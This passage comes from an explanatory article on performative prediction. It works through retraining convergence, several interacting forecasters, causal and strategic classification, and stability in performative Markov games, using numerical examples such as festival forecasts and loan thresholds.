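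At the junction, $\varepsilon=0.2$, and $\beta=5$ because going is worth 5 more when the other driver yields. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so $\gamma=0$ and the condition fails. Adding a penalty of $\theta^2$ gives $\gamma=2$ and $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma=0.5$. Starting from $\theta=0$, retraining now gives 0.25, 0.125, 0.1875, and eventually converges to 1/6. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of their assumptions fails, retraining may never converge.

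### Two learners that would each settle alone

Suppose a newspaper forecasts that $\theta$ people will attend a yearly festival. An average of $\mu$ people would come without a forecast, and every ten visitors in the forecast attract six more, so average attendance is $\mu+0.6\theta$. With squared error, $\beta=\gamma=2$, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and here it is 0.6. Each year's forecast is $\mu$ plus 0.6 times the last one, and the forecasts settle where $\theta=\mu+0.6\theta$, or $\theta=2.5\mu$. If $\mu=100$ and the first forecast is 100, the newspaper then prints 160, 196 and about 218, and its forecasts approach 250.

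Now suppose a second newspaper has the same influence, so average attendance is $100+0.6\theta_1+0.6\theta_2$. If both start at 100 and retrain every year, their forecasts go from 100 to 220, then 364, then 537. Their influences add up to 1.2, which is more than 1, so the forecasts diverge even though each newspaper's would have settled alone. The forecasts also grow without limit if the newspapers take turns, because when one keeps its forecast at $\theta_2$ until the other has settled, the other ends up at $250+1.5\theta_2$.

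*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a theorem by Narang and colleagues that guarantees convergence if a joint measure of all the learners' influence is below 1. For the two newspapers this measure is 1.2, so the guarantee does not apply. If each newspaper's influence were only 0.3, the condition would hold for three newspapers but not for four.

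Whether smaller steps help depends on the direction of the feedback. If each newspaper moves only a fraction $s$ of the way to its new best fit, the error is multiplied by $1+0.2s$ each round, so it still grows. But forecasts can also discourage the behavior they predict, as when traffic apps warn of a jam and drivers take another road. If the combined influence is −1.2, full retraining overshoots by more each time. Partial steps multiply the error by $1-2.2s$, so they converge for any $s$ below about 0.91.

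In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied this second kind of feedback, where each learner's model pushes a shared outcome in the opposite direction. The learners use exponentiated gradient, a relative of multiplicative weights. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some regularity conditions, play converges to the unique stable point if the learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, play becomes chaotic in some settings once the learners' total influence is large enough.

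In one simulation, the learning rate is 0.05 and the behaviour is chaotic at a total influence of 14. The update formula implies that, at that rate, eight learners can settle at the stable point but nine cannot, if each has an influence of 1 and all start with the same model. A lower rate would let more learners settle, but each new learner adds to the total influence, so no single rate is low enough for every number of learners.

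### Predicting from direct causes

Retraining is unnecessary if the best model stays the same after deployment. Kulynych (2022), in *Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability*, showed that predicting from causal features can achieve this even when the model changes its environment.

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income, and applicants respond by earning more. The distribution of incomes changes, but if income still affects repayment in the same way, people with a given income are as likely to repay as before. Retraining then gives the same prediction for each income.

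This argument holds only if deployment does not change the target's mechanism. If the lender charges more interest to people it expects to default, the probability of repayment at a given income changes. In a mechanised game, this dependence would appear as an arrow from the lender's decision rule to the mechanism for repayment.

Hidden causes can also invalidate the argument. If only people with wealthy parents can raise their incomes, and their parents would also help them repay, a given income will predict repayment differently after people respond. The model must be flexible enough to represent the mechanism. If the true relationship is $y=x^2$ and the model is a straight line, the best slope is about 2 for inputs near 1 and about 6 for inputs near 3, so retraining changes the model when the inputs shift.

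One version of Kulynych's result uses only features that directly affect the target. Another uses the target's Markov blanket, which also includes the target's direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects (*Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, 2023). Including effects makes predictions more accurate but adds a risk. For example, if people respond to flood forecasts by tampering with the river gauge, the old relationship between the gauge's readings and flooding no longer holds.

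*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) distinguishes the Markov blanket, which is best for prediction in a single environment, from the "stable blanket", which is best when predictions must also work in new environments. The Brief's *When predictions face adversarial interventions* (2026) summarises a related result by Kühne, Schur and Peters that predictors based on a stable blanket do at least as well against a strategic adversary as those based only on direct causes.

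### Gaming and real improvement

People who want a favourable prediction may change a feature without changing the outcome, which is called gaming, or they may improve the outcome itself. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) give the example of an insurer that charges less to people who have taken a driving course. If the course makes people drive more safely, the discount reduces accidents, and taking the course still predicts them. If careful drivers were simply more likely to take the course, the discount also attracts less careful drivers, and taking it becomes a worse predictor.

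Past data may not reveal which explanation is right, but the insurer can experiment. Shavit and colleagues showed that in a linear setting, a decision-maker can offer different rules to different groups, observe how their outcomes change, and find the rule that improves outcomes most. This works even if some causes of the outcome are hidden.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a classifier based only on causal features makes no errors after people adapt. Suppose loan applicants with a secure family background repay if they earn at least 40,000, while others repay only if they earn at least 60,000. A lender that can't see family background can't tell which applicants earning between 40,000 and 60,000 will repay.

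If the lender approves only applicants who earn at least 60,000, and everyone is willing and able to raise their income by up to 20,000 to get a loan, everyone who started at 40,000 or more reaches the threshold and repays. The lender refuses everyone else, all of whom would have defaulted. The rule also works if people can raise their incomes by 30,000, because those who started between 30,000 and 40,000 also become able to repay. If they can add only 10,000, the lender wrongly refuses people with a secure background who started between 40,000 and 50,000.

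The general theorem assumes that the causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome. It also assumes that people can manage the effort needed to move out of the range where the hidden factor matters, and that improving a causal feature never makes the outcome worse. If the lender also rewarded a qualification that had no effect on repayment, applicants could work on that instead and remain unable to repay.

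When outcomes do involve chance, Góis and colleagues proved a weaker result. The best causal classifier for the old data has a bounded loss after adaptation, while one that also uses non-causal features can have an arbitrarily large loss. But the causal classifier leaves out useful information, so it may be less accurate if people adapt little. In simulations with one causal and one non-causal feature, the best classifier's weight on the non-causal feature shrank as people's ability to adapt increased, and eventually reached zero. The simulated causal feature was independent of the hidden factor, but a real applicant's income probably depends on their family background.

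Under the study's assumptions, a lender that anticipates adaptation is stricter, which leaves applicants worse off in the short term. Applicants can still gain overall if taking a loan they can't repay harms them enough.

### When a prediction changes the outcome itself

Causal features are not enough if a prediction affects the outcome directly, as when a high predicted risk of default raises a borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a simple case where the outcome is a function of the features plus $\alpha$ times the prediction. If the deployed model changes, the squared error of a predictor fitted to the old data rises by $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the festival example, where $\alpha=0.6$, changing a newspaper's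 forecast from 100 to 250 makes a predictor fitted to the old data too low by $0.6\times150=90$ people on average.

One remedy is to record each prediction and use it as an input when modelling the outcome. The relationship between the features, the prediction and the outcome can then stay the same even when the deployed model changes. But the recorded predictions have to vary enough. If a newspaper forecasts every year that 250 people will come, and an average of 250 do, the data fit both "100 plus 0.6 times the forecast" and "250 whatever the forecast", so they can't show whether the forecast affects attendance.

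Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified three situations where past data can reveal the effect of predictions, subject to further conditions:

- The predictions include some randomness.
- The deployed model is a more complex function of the features than the outcome's own dependence on them.
- The predictions take only a few separate values, while the features affect the outcome continuously.

The analysis also assumes that each prediction affects only the person it concerns. At the junction, a driver may learn from others that the car always stops, so recording only how the car behaves towards that driver would miss part of the effect.

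### Randomising over past models

Learners can reach a form of stability under much weaker assumptions by using a mixture of models. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a learner runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm for $T$ rounds and then picks one of its past models at random each time, the mixture is performatively stable up to an error of regret divided by $T$. This means that no single model would do better on average by more than this error on the data the mixture produces. The theorem requires bounded losses but allows people to respond to predictions in any way.

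The proof uses the fact that a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data. The responding population can be treated as this adversary, and the remaining random errors average to zero.

Suppose a road is jammed whenever an app puts the probability of a jam at ½ or less, and clear otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and an app that learns only from the previous day alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1. An app that starts at 0 and then forecasts the average of all past days produces 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, approaching ½. The mixture of these forecasts becomes stable, since hardly any fixed forecast would have had a lower squared error on the same days. But the road still alternates between jammed and clear.

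Mixtures also avoid a computational obstacle. Finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is above 1, according to a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that Farina and Perdomo cite.

The theorem extends to any number of learners if they all use no-regret algorithms. The mixture is then taken over the record of their joint behaviour, much like a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the learners have to pick the same past round to reproduce it. Suppose the two newspapers use gradient descent and can forecast at most 1,000 visitors. Both forecasts climb to 1,000, and an average of 1,300 people then come. The forecasts are stable because no permitted forecast fits that turnout better. Yet if both newspapers had printed 0, they would have been wrong by only 100.

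### Markov games that respond to policies

Deployed agents can also change a Markov game's reward and transition functions, for example when AI assistants alter their users' preferences. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which these functions depend on the joint policy the agents deploy, and assumes that the game is a Markov potential game for every such policy.

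In a performatively stable equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its policy if the rules stay as they are. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no agent gains even after the rules have responded to its change of policy. Sahitaj and colleagues proved that a performatively stable equilibrium exists if the rules respond smoothly enough. They also proved that it is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of

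$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(\omega_r+\frac{\lambda\,\omega_p\sqrt S}{1-\lambda}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the discount factor, $S$ is the number of states, and $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond. This error goes to zero as the response weakens, but the bound can be very loose. With only four states, $\lambda=0.99$ and $\omega_r=\omega_p=0.01$, it is 199, although an agent's total return can be at most 100.

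Independent natural policy gradient converges to an exact performatively stable equilibrium in the last iterate if the agents have exact gradients and the game meets some regularity conditions. For ordinary policy gradient, the error bound has an extra term for the changing rules. In experiments with estimated gradients, ordinary policy gradient generally took longer to converge when the environment responded more strongly, and natural policy gradient was more robust. In one game where the environment overrode 15% of the agents' actions, play reached a region of stable equilibria but could keep oscillating inside it.

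### What stability leaves out

A stable model can perform poorly because it only has to do at least as well as the alternatives on data that its own deployment has already shaped. At the junction, the stable policy of going half the time earns 0, the same as always waiting. Going a quarter of the time earns the maximum, $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$ per crossing.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which also works as an example about students. Suppose a school predicts that students in group A will pass with probability $\tfrac12+\theta$ and those in an equally large group B with probability $\tfrac12-\theta$. Students do better if the school expects them to pass, so the true probabilities are $\tfrac12+\mu+\varepsilon\theta$ and $\tfrac12-\mu-\varepsilon\theta$. With squared error,

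$$\theta_{PS}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{PO}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta_{PO}$ is the performatively optimal value for $\varepsilon$ below ½. At $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the stable model predicts that 64% of group A will pass, and 64% do. The optimal model predicts 75%, though only 67.5% pass. Its squared error is still slightly lower, because it makes each group's results more predictable.

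The stable model can have the highest performative risk. If the groups are equally able ($\mu=0$) and $\varepsilon=0.8$, retraining leads to $\theta=0$, where the school predicts 50% for everyone and has a squared error of 0.25. At $\theta=\tfrac12$, the school predicts that everyone in group A will pass and everyone in group B will fail. Its predictions are correct for 90% of students, and its squared error is 0.1. But these predictions are accurate because they create a difference between the groups, so a lower performative risk is not necessarily better for the students.

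Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the response is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. Stability is also easier to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one can test a model for stability using only the data it produces, while testing for optimality requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

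Stability also doesn't protect against new agents. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but a newcomer can change the data a model produces. If one newspaper's forecast has settled at 250, a second newspaper that copies it raises average attendance to 400, and retraining then diverges. The lender's income-based rule is more robust to newcomers because it doesn't matter who responds or why, as long as the relationship between income and repayment stays the same.

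### Where the response enters

The table below sorts the guarantees by how the other agents respond. The theorems also require the conditions described above, and the inferences go beyond what the cited papers prove.

| Others respond through | What still holds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **The inputs only** | A model based on direct causes can stay the best fit without retraining | Theorem (Kulynych) |
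| **The inputs only** | A causal classifier can make no errors if people are able to improve enough | Theorem (Góis and colleagues) |
| **Actions the learner observes** | Recorded predictions can reveal how new predictions would affect outcomes | Theorem (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues) |
| **Actions the learner observes** | A model that takes co-players' actions as inputs stays valid when their policies change, but the learner still has to predict those actions | Inference |
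| **An unobserved part of the outcome mechanism** | Retraining converges if the response is weak enough | Theorem (Perdomo and colleagues) |
| **An unobserved part of the outcome mechanism** | No-regret learning produces a stable mixture | Theorem (Farina and Perdomo) |
| **An unobserved part of the outcome mechanism** | Neither kind of stability ensures good results with new agents | Inference |

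Better records can sometimes make an unobserved response observable. For example, a lender that records each applicant's interest rate can separate the rate's effect on repayment from the effect of income, if people with similar incomes have paid different rates.
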